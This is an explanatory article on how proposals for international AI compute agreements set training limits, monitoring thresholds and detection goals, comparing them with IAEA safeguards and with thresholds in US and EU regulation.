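# Quantified detection goals in proposals for verifying international AI compute agreements

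## What is a detection goal, and how is AI compute counted?

Developers train large AI models by running thousands of specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done in such a training run. More compute generally yields a more capable model, and the chips that supply it are expensive and come from very few factories. Most proposals for international limits on AI development therefore set those limits in terms of compute. No such agreement is in force, and every figure below is only a proposed value.

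States that distrust each other will want to check compliance with an agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses "verify" to mean the ability to detect a breach. A detection goal specifies how good that ability has to be. The proposals contain many other numbers that can easily be mistaken for detection goals.

A training limit is the amount of compute above which a training run is illegal. A monitoring threshold is a lower amount, above which a developer must declare the activity, obtain a licence or accept inspectors. A detection target is the smallest violation that the monitoring has to catch. Developers and governments must comply with the limit and the threshold, and whoever does the monitoring must meet the target.

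A rule can set a limit and a monitoring threshold without setting a detection goal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, with approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. If a government copied only those two numbers into law, its inspectors would not know whether they had to catch a run that exceeds the limit by a tenth or only one that exceeds it tenfold. They also would not know whether they had to catch it before the model is finished or could do so a year later.

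The same proposal forbids anyone to keep more than 16 NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If that were also the detection target, inspectors would have to find a couple of servers in a basement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find facilities of about 10,000 such chips and may miss smaller ones. A law can forbid more than its enforcers can detect, as speed limits do. But a government that wants to know whether a rival is cheating needs to know how large a violation the monitoring would catch, and it can't learn that from the legal limit.

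### Quantity, time and probability

The usual model for a complete detection goal comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. AI researchers have borrowed freely from the agency's work. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of its verification tools for use on AI. The form of the agency's goals is easier to apply to AI than the tools are. Its standard safeguards text calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material but defines neither term. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), an advisory group of technical experts spent several years turning this requirement into numbers. The group chose four parameters, which it called detection goals: a significant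 quantity, a detection time, a detection probability and a false-alarm probability. In 1977 it submitted values for them, which the agency accepted as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary still lists a significant quantity as 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The detection times come from the 2001 edition and roughly correspond to the time a state would need to make the material into bomb components if it had everything else ready.

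| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

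According to the 2001 edition, the agency also selects a detection probability in advance when inspectors check a site's accounts of its material: 90% for a "high" level of assurance and 20% for a "low" one. It designs its sampling plans to match. It usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, because its staff must investigate every discrepancy. A complete goal thus has a quantity, a time and a probability. Raising that probability can mean more false alarms, since inspectors would catch every violation if they flagged every site, including the compliant ones.

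The IAEA glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which one can no longer rule out that a state could build a device, allowing for losses in processing. The glossary cautions against confusing it with a critical mass, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that it is often wrongly described as the least material that makes a bomb. The United States Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. Cochran cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a technically capable state could produce a 20-kiloton explosion with 3 kg. The group wanted the IAEA's values for weapon-usable material cut by a factor of about eight. Moore explains that the values are hard to change because halving the plutonium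 figure would require inspectors to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money.

The nuclear numbers are disputed, and some may be wrong, but critics can dispute them only because the agency wrote them down. Cochran can compare the one-month goal for unirradiated metal with the agency's own estimate of 7 to 10 days for conversion and ask why the goal is so much longer. That comparison would be impossible if the agency had described the goal only in qualitative terms.

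Much of the writing on AI describes detection goals with adjectives instead of numbers. Wasil and colleagues want warning signs that are "early", meaning that they come before a state has gained any meaningful advantage from its violation, and "reliable", meaning that detection would be very likely. The first describes the time in a detection goal and the second the probability. Koopmanschap and Barten state success criteria for each part of a monitoring system. For hidden chips, the criterion is that monitors detect "all" existing chips above the threshold. That amounts to a probability of 100%, which no inspectorate can promise, and the criterion sets no deadline.

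A detection probability is the chance of an alarm if a violation takes place. It is also easy to confuse with confidence that a state is complying, which is what *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* refers to when it says that monitors might conclude that an actor is compliant with 90% probability. That confidence also depends on how likely a party thought cheating was before the monitoring. Suppose the party put the chance of cheating at one in ten, and the monitoring has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If no alarm is raised, the chance of cheating falls to about 1% with a detection probability of 90%, but only to about 9% with a detection probability of 20%.

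### Units of compute

Proposals express the quantity in an AI detection goal in several units. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, and Wasil and colleagues put the largest runs as of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Proposals set thresholds in either unit.

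Chips differ in speed, so it helps to count them in a common unit. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, the peak speed of a single H100. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it ignores memory and the connections between chips, both of which affect how well a cluster can train a model.

Simple arithmetic leads from chips to training compute:

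training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. Chips always fall short of the peak, mostly because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For example, 1,000 H100s have a combined peak speed of 9.89 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, they run at about 3.96 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Over 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, they perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the training limit that Scher and colleagues suggest.

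The result depends on the assumed utilisation and number format. When estimating the cost of a training run, Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, a less precise format in which an H100 runs about twice as fast. The same 1,000 chips would then perform nearly 8 × 10^24 FLOP in the same 90 days. An inspector could therefore count every chip correctly and still be wrong about the compute by a factor of two or three.

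Rearranging the formula gives the time a violator needs. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 1,000 H100s pass 10^24 FLOP after 29 days, 10,000 take about three days, and 100 take nearly ten months. These times are the closest AI equivalent of the agency's conversion times, but they shrink in proportion to the number of chips, as long as the violator can make the larger cluster work efficiently. The agency's times depend on the form of the material, so a state with twice as much plutonium metal does not get its first bomb in half the time. A single deadline for detecting AI violations of every size would therefore be too slow for large ones or needlessly strict for small ones.

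Compute can also be estimated without counting chips. The European Commission (2025) attached an annex on training compute to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. A note by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*, explains that a developer may either track the use of its chips or calculate the number of operations from the model's design. The second method needs the developer's cooperation, which a state with something to hide will not offer. Outsiders may have to estimate compute from electricity use instead. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt for each. Wasil and colleagues think that an accurate reading of a data centre's energy supply would give a reasonable estimate of its operations, but that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

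### Declared chips and hidden chips

A state can break a limit on compute in two ways. It can misuse chips that the monitors know about, for instance by doing a prohibited training run in a declared data centre and describing it as something else, or it can keep chips in places the monitors do not know about. Wasil and colleagues therefore name unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres as the violations that verification has to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows the IAEA's terms for the corresponding checks, in which inspectors must establish that a state's declarations are correct and complete.

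Monitors at a declared site know how many chips it has, so they can use the formula to calculate the most it could compute in a month. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, an agreement could add resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared workloads to see whether the results match. If doubts remain, the inspectors can have the power cut. A detection target in FLOP makes sense at such a site because there is a workload to examine.

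None of this helps with a hidden facility until someone finds it. The search can use satellites, electricity data, customs records, financial intelligence and informants, but the evader can affect how well each of them works. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification? (2026)* examines whether heat, sound or appearance would reveal "dark compute" placed under the sea. Koopmanschap and Barten add a task that lies between the two violations, tracking newly made chips from the factory to a monitored site, since any chip that goes missing on the way becomes a hidden chip.

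The nuclear record suggests that violations at undeclared facilities deserve more worry than violations at declared ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the early safeguards system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. All of these secret programmes came to light, or their governments gave them up, before they produced a bomb. Governments then strengthened the system, and Baker knows of no major failure of the stronger version. The International Atomic Energy Agency now has separate objectives for detecting the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in a country.

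The IAEA's 90% and 20% detection probabilities apply to accounting for material that a state has declared, not to finding a secret plant. An AI agreement that copied them for declared chips would still lack a detection probability for hidden ones.

The quantity used for one violation also cannot be used for the other. Monitors cannot measure a hidden facility's workload before they find it, so the detection target has to be a number of chips, and the formula then sets the deadline. If the target is 1,000 H100s and the training limit is 10^24 FLOP, the chips could reach the limit about a month after being switched on, so a one-year deadline for finding them would be eleven months too late.

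## Which proposals give figures, and what do the figures cover?

An appendix to Koopmanschap and Barten's paper contains the most recent list of figures for an AI agreement. The list covers eight works and sorts their thresholds into "strict" ones, which prohibit whatever exceeds them, and "regulated" ones, which require a licence or monitoring. By their count, four works give figures, and the other four study verification methods without specifying a limit.

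One entry listed as a prohibition is only an example in the original text, and a limit listed under processing speed restricts how fast a model may run, not the size of a cluster. The list also omits the first proposals, from 2023, several of which set much lower limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a number of these early proposals. All of these texts come from researchers and campaigners, not governments.

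### The same number in different rules

Four proposals contain the figure of 10^24 FLOP. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) makes it the "moratorium threshold". States would have to prohibit developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using any AI system above it. Between a "danger threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and that level, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. A month earlier, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) had suggested a moratorium at 10^24 FLOP in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, under which only a single international consortium could go on developing more advanced models.

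The other two uses differ more. According to Scholefield and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, uses 10^24 FLOP as a threshold for regulation and would require firms to have a licence for large training runs. The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers only new training runs, so people could keep using existing models.

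These rules would treat the same model very differently. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Miotti's treaty would make it illegal to train such a model or keep a copy. The MIRI draft would let people keep using it but ban training another like it. Trager's scheme would require a licence. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (2023), which Scholefield and colleagues also describe, would allow only a joint international laboratory to carry out training runs above 10^23 FLOP, such as this one. It would prohibit runs above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for everyone.

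The ban on possession would also change what inspectors have to look for. A training run of this size occupies many chips for days or weeks, but a violator can store a finished model as a file without any AI chips. A detection target in FLOP or chips would therefore not cover possession.

Two proposals would not require the developer of gpt-oss-120B to report the run on the basis of its size. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors, first published in 2024) would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite the April 2025 edition. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) uses the same two figures, but its lower one triggers a duty to report the compute to a regulator. Koopmanschap and Barten describe that figure as a licensing threshold too, although the licences Aguirre proposes depend mainly on what a system can do.

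In less than two years, the threshold at which Miotti's proposals ban training rose by a factor of 1,000, from 10^24 FLOP in his treaty to 10^27 in *A Narrow Path*. The threshold at which regulation starts rose by a factor of 10,000, from 10^21 to 10^25. The two reviews list different thresholds for the two proposals. Scholefield and colleagues, who credit the treaty to Miotti and Akash Wasil, list it at 10^21, where regulation starts. Koopmanschap and Barten list *A Narrow Path* under the heading of strict limits at 10^27, where training is prohibited. Comparing those two figures would wrongly suggest that Miotti had relaxed his position by a factor of a million.

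### What counts towards the total

A limit in FLOP also depends on which operations count. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as a single-precision operation, which uses 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and read literally, the treaty would not count those operations. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, but a state could still use it as a loophole.

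Aguirre counts far more, including every computation that could have affected a model's output: data preparation, training, fine-tuning, and the training of other models whose outputs served as training data. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and then 10^23 FLOP to train a small one to imitate it, a common technique called distillation. Aguirre would count slightly more than 10^26 FLOP for the small model, about a thousand times the compute used in its own training run. Models that the developer trained and then discarded do not count towards the one it kept. The cap of 10^27 FLOP covers everything that goes into an output, including the compute for running the model.

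An inspector can check a limit on single runs by calculating what the chips at one site could have computed. Checking Aguirre's cap would require the history of every model that contributed to the final one, including any trained at other sites. Aguirre would begin with good-faith estimates from developers and move towards cryptographically attested totals attached to each output.

The MIRI draft addresses part of the same problem with a second limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* confirms that the draft prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is further training after a model's main training run, for instance to improve how it follows instructions or solves problems. Without this limit, a developer could legally spend almost 10^24 FLOP improving an existing model, since existing models would stay in use.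 *A Narrow Path* gives no figure for this. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, a developer would need a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however much compute the modifications use. Monitors can't check such a rule by measuring compute, because they would have to know what the modified model can do.

### Limits on speed and on numbers of chips

Some proposals also limit hardware directly, in FLOP/s or in chips. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, 10^17 FLOP/s is about 100 H100s, 10^18 about 1,000, 10^19 about 10,000 and 10^20 about 100,000.

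According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for clusters from 10^17 FLOP/s and prohibit them at 10^19 FLOP/s. They also list a strict limit of 10^20 FLOP/s for Aguirre. In his own text, this figure caps the rate of computation behind a model's outputs, not the size of a training cluster, so it does not mean he would permit clusters ten times as large. He wants to prevent AI systems from operating too quickly, and the cap would apply to a model in use even if training it had taken little compute.

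Aguirre's figure for clusters is a monitoring threshold. Chips in a cluster that has fast internal connections and can reach 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing. The governor would receive data on how the chips are being used and could withhold permission. These rules would start in the United States, by executive order or through an existing agency, and an international agreement would follow. The international agency would then settle the limits with its members, so the agreement's figures remain negotiable.

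The smallest cluster figure is the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues put the cost of that much hardware at about $500,000 in 2025. The MIRI draft allows much larger data centres as long as inspectors can monitor what the chips do. *A Narrow Path* allows clusters hundreds of times as large as the MIRI draft's limit but, as Koopmanschap and Barten classify it, prohibits any cluster above 10^19 FLOP/s.

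Miotti's 2023 treaty proposal gives no figure for hardware. States would report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware", and the reporting procedure would have to make it possible to detect secret facilities that hold them. The treaty defines advanced hardware as chips that can be used to build systems above the danger threshold. It does not define "large", so neither a government nor an inspector could tell from the text whether a university cluster of 200 chips had to be declared.

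### Works that leave the figure open

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for stopping large training runs, called a Compute Pause Button. Its figures are examples of monitoring thresholds from other proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues write that regulatory proposals often cite figures such as 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster or 10^25 FLOP as an "initial ceiling", and that crossing them triggers closer scrutiny. An international or multilateral body would set the actual limits, and a panel of experts would revise them. Koopmanschap and Barten's later table nevertheless lists the proposal with a strict limit of 10^25 FLOP. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the table may reflect what the group had in mind.

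The campaign group PauseAI proposes requiring an international agency's approval for new training runs above a certain size, such as one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It would also allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if their safety can be guaranteed. Scholefield and colleagues report a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the same proposal. The parameter and compute thresholds are far apart, since a developer can train a model with a billion parameters using a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP. According to the review, PauseAI admits that capabilities are hard to predict and that a threshold based on them may be hard to enforce.

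Other proposals give no figure of their own. Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers above a compute threshold would face audits and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause their work. They call how to calculate the threshold and where to set it a research priority. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* asks for global compute thresholds that would fall as algorithms improve, but its list of core components contains no number. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, whose proposal Scholefield and colleagues review, use two levels of risk instead of compute. Only an international laboratory could develop models above the "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop models above the "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards exist. Risk is closer than compute to what people fear from AI, but monitors have no instrument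 that measures it.

The four verification studies in Koopmanschap and Barten's list do not specify a limit, because each describes methods that negotiators could use for agreements with different limits. The studies are the paper by Wasil and colleagues; *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart; *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues; and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. Baker and colleagues do hint at a scale, since they have in mind activities that use thousands of high-end AI chips.

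Leaving out the compute threshold does little harm for declared sites. Inspectors, cameras and reruns of declared workloads serve much the same purpose whether the limit is 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this part of verification does not fundamentally depend on the threshold. They conclude that detecting hidden sites does depend on it, because smaller sites are harder to find. A study that recommends satellite surveillance therefore can't establish whether satellites are good enough unless it says how much hidden compute would matter.

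Their survey of measures also shows that limits and search methods often appear in different documents. All four verification studies include ways of finding hidden facilities, such as satellites and protection for whistleblowers, but none sets a limit. Aguirre sets precise limits, but Koopmanschap and Barten find none of these search methods in his plan, which relies on controls in the chips and on the small number of companies that make them. The main exception is the MIRI draft, which has figures for training, post-training and clusters, and a broad set of methods for locating chips.

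### The figures side by side

The table lists the proposals by date, with the verification studies at the end. The entries for Trager and Bilge and the 10^25 FLOP figure for PauseAI come from Scholefield and colleagues. The entries for *A Narrow Path*, for Scher and Thiergart, and for Harack come from Koopmanschap and Barten's review. A dash in the last two columns of those rows means only that the review mentions no figure.

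| Date | Authors | Training limit (FLOP) | Monitoring threshold (FLOP) | Cluster size | Time to detection | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Trager and colleagues | — | 10^24, licence | — | — | — |
| 2023 | Bilge | 10^23 outside a joint laboratory; 2.5 × 10^25 for all | — | — | — | — |
| October 2023 | Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis | 10^24 outside the consortium | No figure | — | — | — |
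| November 2023 | Miotti | 10^24 | 10^21 | "Large concentrations" | Before or immediately after a run crosses the limit | — |
| 2024 | PauseAI | Above GPT-4, unless safe | 10^25; one billion parameters as an example | — | — | — |
| March 2025 | Aguirre | 10^27, including use of the model | 10^25, report | 10^18 FLOP/s, remote permission | Quarterly reports by developers | — |
| March 2025 | Scholefield and colleagues | — | Left to research | — | — | — |
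| April 2025 | Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25, licence | 10^19 FLOP/s, ban; 10^17, licence | — | — |
| June 2025 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Left to a governing body | 10^25 as an example | 10^20 FLOP/s as an example | "Near real-time" | — |
| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | Over 16 H100s, ban outside monitored sites | Report and halt after discovery | — |
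| 2024 | Wasil and colleagues | Open | Open | Open | "Early" | "Reliable" |
| 2025 | Scher and Thiergart; Harack and colleagues | Open | Open | Open | — | — |
| 2025 | Baker and colleagues | Open | Open | Thousands of chips, implied | — | 90% confidence in compliance, as an illustration |

The thresholds in the general training bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, which greatly affects how hard a hidden cluster would be to find. At 40% utilisation, a violator would need about 80 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP within a year and about 80,000 to reach 10^27. The smaller cluster would fit in a single room, while the larger would draw roughly as much power as a small city. Both would violate "the training limit", but a monitoring system that is certain to find the larger cluster could have no chance of finding the smaller one.

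The limits do not converge over time either. They start at 10^24 FLOP in the drafts of late 2023, rise to 10^27 in Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* in the spring of 2025, and return to 10^24 in the MIRI draft that November. Monitoring thresholds vary even more, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The ratio between the limit and the monitoring threshold varies less. Aguirre, *A Narrow Path* and the MIRI draft start monitoring or reporting at a hundredth of the compute they prohibit, and Miotti's treaty at a thousandth. This gap helps detection at declared sites. To pass off a prohibited run as one too small to declare, a developer has to understate its compute by a factor of at least 100, far more than honest disagreement about utilisation or number formats could explain.

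The column for cluster size has gaps, and its entries are hard to compare because some are bans, some trigger a licence and one is a phrase. The time column contains no deadline for detection in days or months. Miotti's treaty comes closest to setting one. Its article on emergency plans would have states demonstrate at regular intervals that they can "swiftly detect and halt" dangerous development, for example by stopping a run before or immediately after it crosses the limit. This standard is very demanding because a cluster of 10,000 H100s passes 10^24 FLOP in about three days, so a state could meet it only if it was already monitoring the cluster during the run. The state would also have to find any undeclared cluster before it had done any harm, and the treaty does not explain how.

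The other entries in that column measure something else. Aguirre's quarterly reports would be frequent enough for his limit, because even 100,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10^27 FLOP. But developers submit these reports, and one who is cheating will not report it. The MIRI draft requires a state that discovers a training run above the thresholds to report and halt it (*Article IV*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies). The obligation begins with the discovery, so it does not limit how long the run could stay secret. Al Ramiah and colleagues hope that tracking chip ownership will reveal violations in "near real-time", but this describes how fast a database works, not how long a search would take.

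The last column has the fewest entries, and its only percentage refers to confidence that a state is complying. When Aguirre discusses human control over AI systems in his essay, he writes that a guarantee should consist of a number for the probability of an event and a reason to believe that number. But his provisions for enforcing the compute caps give no probability of catching a violation.

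## How many of the figures were taken from national regulation?

Most of the figures in these proposals can't have been taken from existing regulation. Two values, 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster, also appear in rules that governments adopted in 2023 and 2024. But American lawmakers have mostly settled on 10^26 operations, which none of the international proposals uses, and the proposals' most common training limits, 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, don't appear in the main American and European rules. The drafters seem to have borrowed the practice of regulating by compute more than the numbers.

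### The thresholds in national law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). Companies also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, if its machines were in a single data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

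The order instructed the Secretary to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, and these figures applied only until the Secretary had defined them. The order gives no reason for the values, although the two main ones are consistent with each other. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take about 29 days to train a model at the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

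President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and later signed another on testing AI models before release. Commentators quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* discuss a federal preview of up to 30 days and say the government might classify the thresholds that trigger it. One objects that company researchers would then not know whether the order applied to the model they were training. A treaty could not reuse a classified threshold, because foreign inspectors would have to know it.

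Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities", and therefore as posing systemic risk, unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which follows the consolidated law as of 27 July 2026, still gives this figure.

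In California, SB 1047 would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The state's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, use the same threshold. They require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) controlled exports of AI chips and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For the weights of unpublished models, the threshold was again 10^26 operations. The rule measured chips by "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in its number format. An exception for small orders let exporters send a single buyer up to 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s. That is more than 100 times the number that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep outside monitored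 facilities. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded the rule on 13 May 2025, according to The Future Society's *European AI Compute*.

| Rule | Date | Figure | Consequence of exceeding it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 2023 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological models; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Reports to the government | Revoked, January 2025 |
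| EU AI Act | 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | 10^26 operations | Safety duties for developers | Vetoed |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 2025 | 10^26 operations for weights; about 1,700 H100s a year for small orders | Export licence | Rescinded, May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | 10^26 operations | Safety plans, incident reports | In force |
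| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | 10^26 operations | Safety plans, incident reports | Enacted |

### Where regulators drew the line, and why

As far as the record shows, regulators chose these numbers by looking at the largest models of the day. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) sort possible thresholds by how they compare with the largest existing models. In mid-2024, a threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 operations would have covered only models larger than any yet trained, while one between 10^25 and 10^26 would have included the leading models. Heim and Koessler call anything between 10^24 and 10^25 very cautious, because it would burden many developers whose models may turn out to be harmless.

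The American order covered only future models, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported one above its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had already officially passed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives GPT-4's training compute as 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one.

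The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is meant "to capture the most advanced models", which only a handful of companies then developed. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary so that it reflects the state of the art. This explains why the number is near the frontier, but it does not connect the number with any particular harm, such as help with a biological weapon. The American order does name a harm in its rules for cloud providers, which treat a model as potentially useful for malicious cyber activity if it needs more than 10^26 operations and is trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. This presumption, too, applied only until the Secretary set other criteria, and the order does not explain why the danger would begin at that level.

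That is less of a flaw than it sounds, because regulators want the threshold to serve as what Heim and Koessler call an "initial filter". A developer estimates how much compute a planned model will need, which it can do cheaply before training starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer informs the regulator and tests the model, and the results help determine which safeguards the model needs. The threshold shows the government what companies are building and makes the companies spend money on understanding the risks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls much the same idea a "regulatory trigger".

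Other fields have similar filters. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union has to assess the risks it creates for society, but this doesn't mean that a platform with 44 million is considered harmless. In comments on a draft report about frontier AI for California, the legal research institute LawAI wrote that there is usually no clear change of category at some "talismanic number", but that governments in every other field draw such lines anyway.

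### Which proposals cite the law

Scholefield and colleagues write that the thresholds in the EU AI Act, the American order and SB 1047 set a precedent for international proposals, but that the international proposals generally use lower ones. The precedent is therefore mainly for the method of basing a rule on training compute.

Some of the figures were published before Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, so they cannot have been taken from it. Trager and his co-authors published their 10^24 FLOP threshold in August, and the proposal for an international consortium, with the same figure, followed in mid-October. Miotti's treaty came out in November, after the order, but it would start regulation at 10^21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the order's figure.

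A matching figure doesn't prove borrowing either. Nearly all the training thresholds are one of the seven whole powers of ten from 10^21 to 10^27, so some matches are bound to occur by chance. Three rules with little else in common use 10^23: the order's figure for biological models, the MIRI draft's limit on post-training, and the level above which Bilge would allow only a joint laboratory to train.

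Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP for three proposals and 10^20 FLOP/s for one. The evidence of borrowing is strongest for the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues. They favor compute thresholds partly because such thresholds build on existing policy, and they name the EU AI Act and the former American order. They don't say which regulatory proposals their two example figures come from, but the likely sources are the Act, which contains 10^25 FLOP, and the order, which contains 10^20 FLOP/s.

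The table by Koopmanschap and Barten repeats the EU's 10^25 figure but lists it as the threshold for a ban. In the EU, a company whose model passes that figure has to notify the Commission but can go on training. A reader who recognised the number could easily think that the EU had banned such models.

Aguirre would require reports from 10^25 FLOP, as the EU does, but for this duty he cites the American order, which set the level at 10^26. He describes the order's reporting as similar to his own but less detailed, and he wants a stronger replacement. He criticises the EU AI Act's limited reach and does not present it as the source of his number. He explains the number in terms of hardware. His threshold for clusters, 10^18 FLOP/s, is roughly 1,000 H100s, and such a cluster would take several months to perform 10^25 FLOP. He may have known the EU figure, but he could have arrived at his number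 without it.

Aguirre cites no law for his cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, which he presents as a starting value that governments could adjust. The same number appears in the American order, but the order applied it to the size of a cluster, while Aguirre applies it to the speed of a model in use. He may have taken the number from the order, but this difference in purpose makes that doubtful.

The remaining match is the licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP in *A Narrow Path*, which Koopmanschap and Barten list without giving an origin. A developer would need permission to cross it, whereas the EU's threshold only requires notice. Scholefield and colleagues report that PauseAI's threshold is also 10^25 FLOP, and they don't trace it to the Act either.

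### The case for reusing a national figure

Negotiators might be wise to borrow a number from existing regulation, even if few drafters did. Companies that sell large models in the EU already have to work out whether training them took more than 10^25 FLOP. A treaty with the same threshold could use the same calculation, and officials on at least one side would already know how to check it.

National rules also come with definitions. The order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" would have closed the loophole in Miotti's treaty, which counts only 32-bit operations. Heim and Koessler advise the EU to use the broader term "operations" in case developers move away from floating-point arithmetic. The Act also lets the Commission change the number without the full approval of the European Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues regard this procedure as a useful model because thresholds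 go out of date quickly.

Reusing national figures could make negotiation easier. If nothing special happens at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, the parties could argue about the right number for years, and a figure that some of them have already accepted at home would be easier to agree on. Belfield proposes a path towards international control in which each step extends something that already exists. Governments would first strengthen their domestic rules. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor them, and eventually only states with certified rules could import advanced chips. He thinks the system could concentrate on the five to ten companies able to afford the largest training runs.

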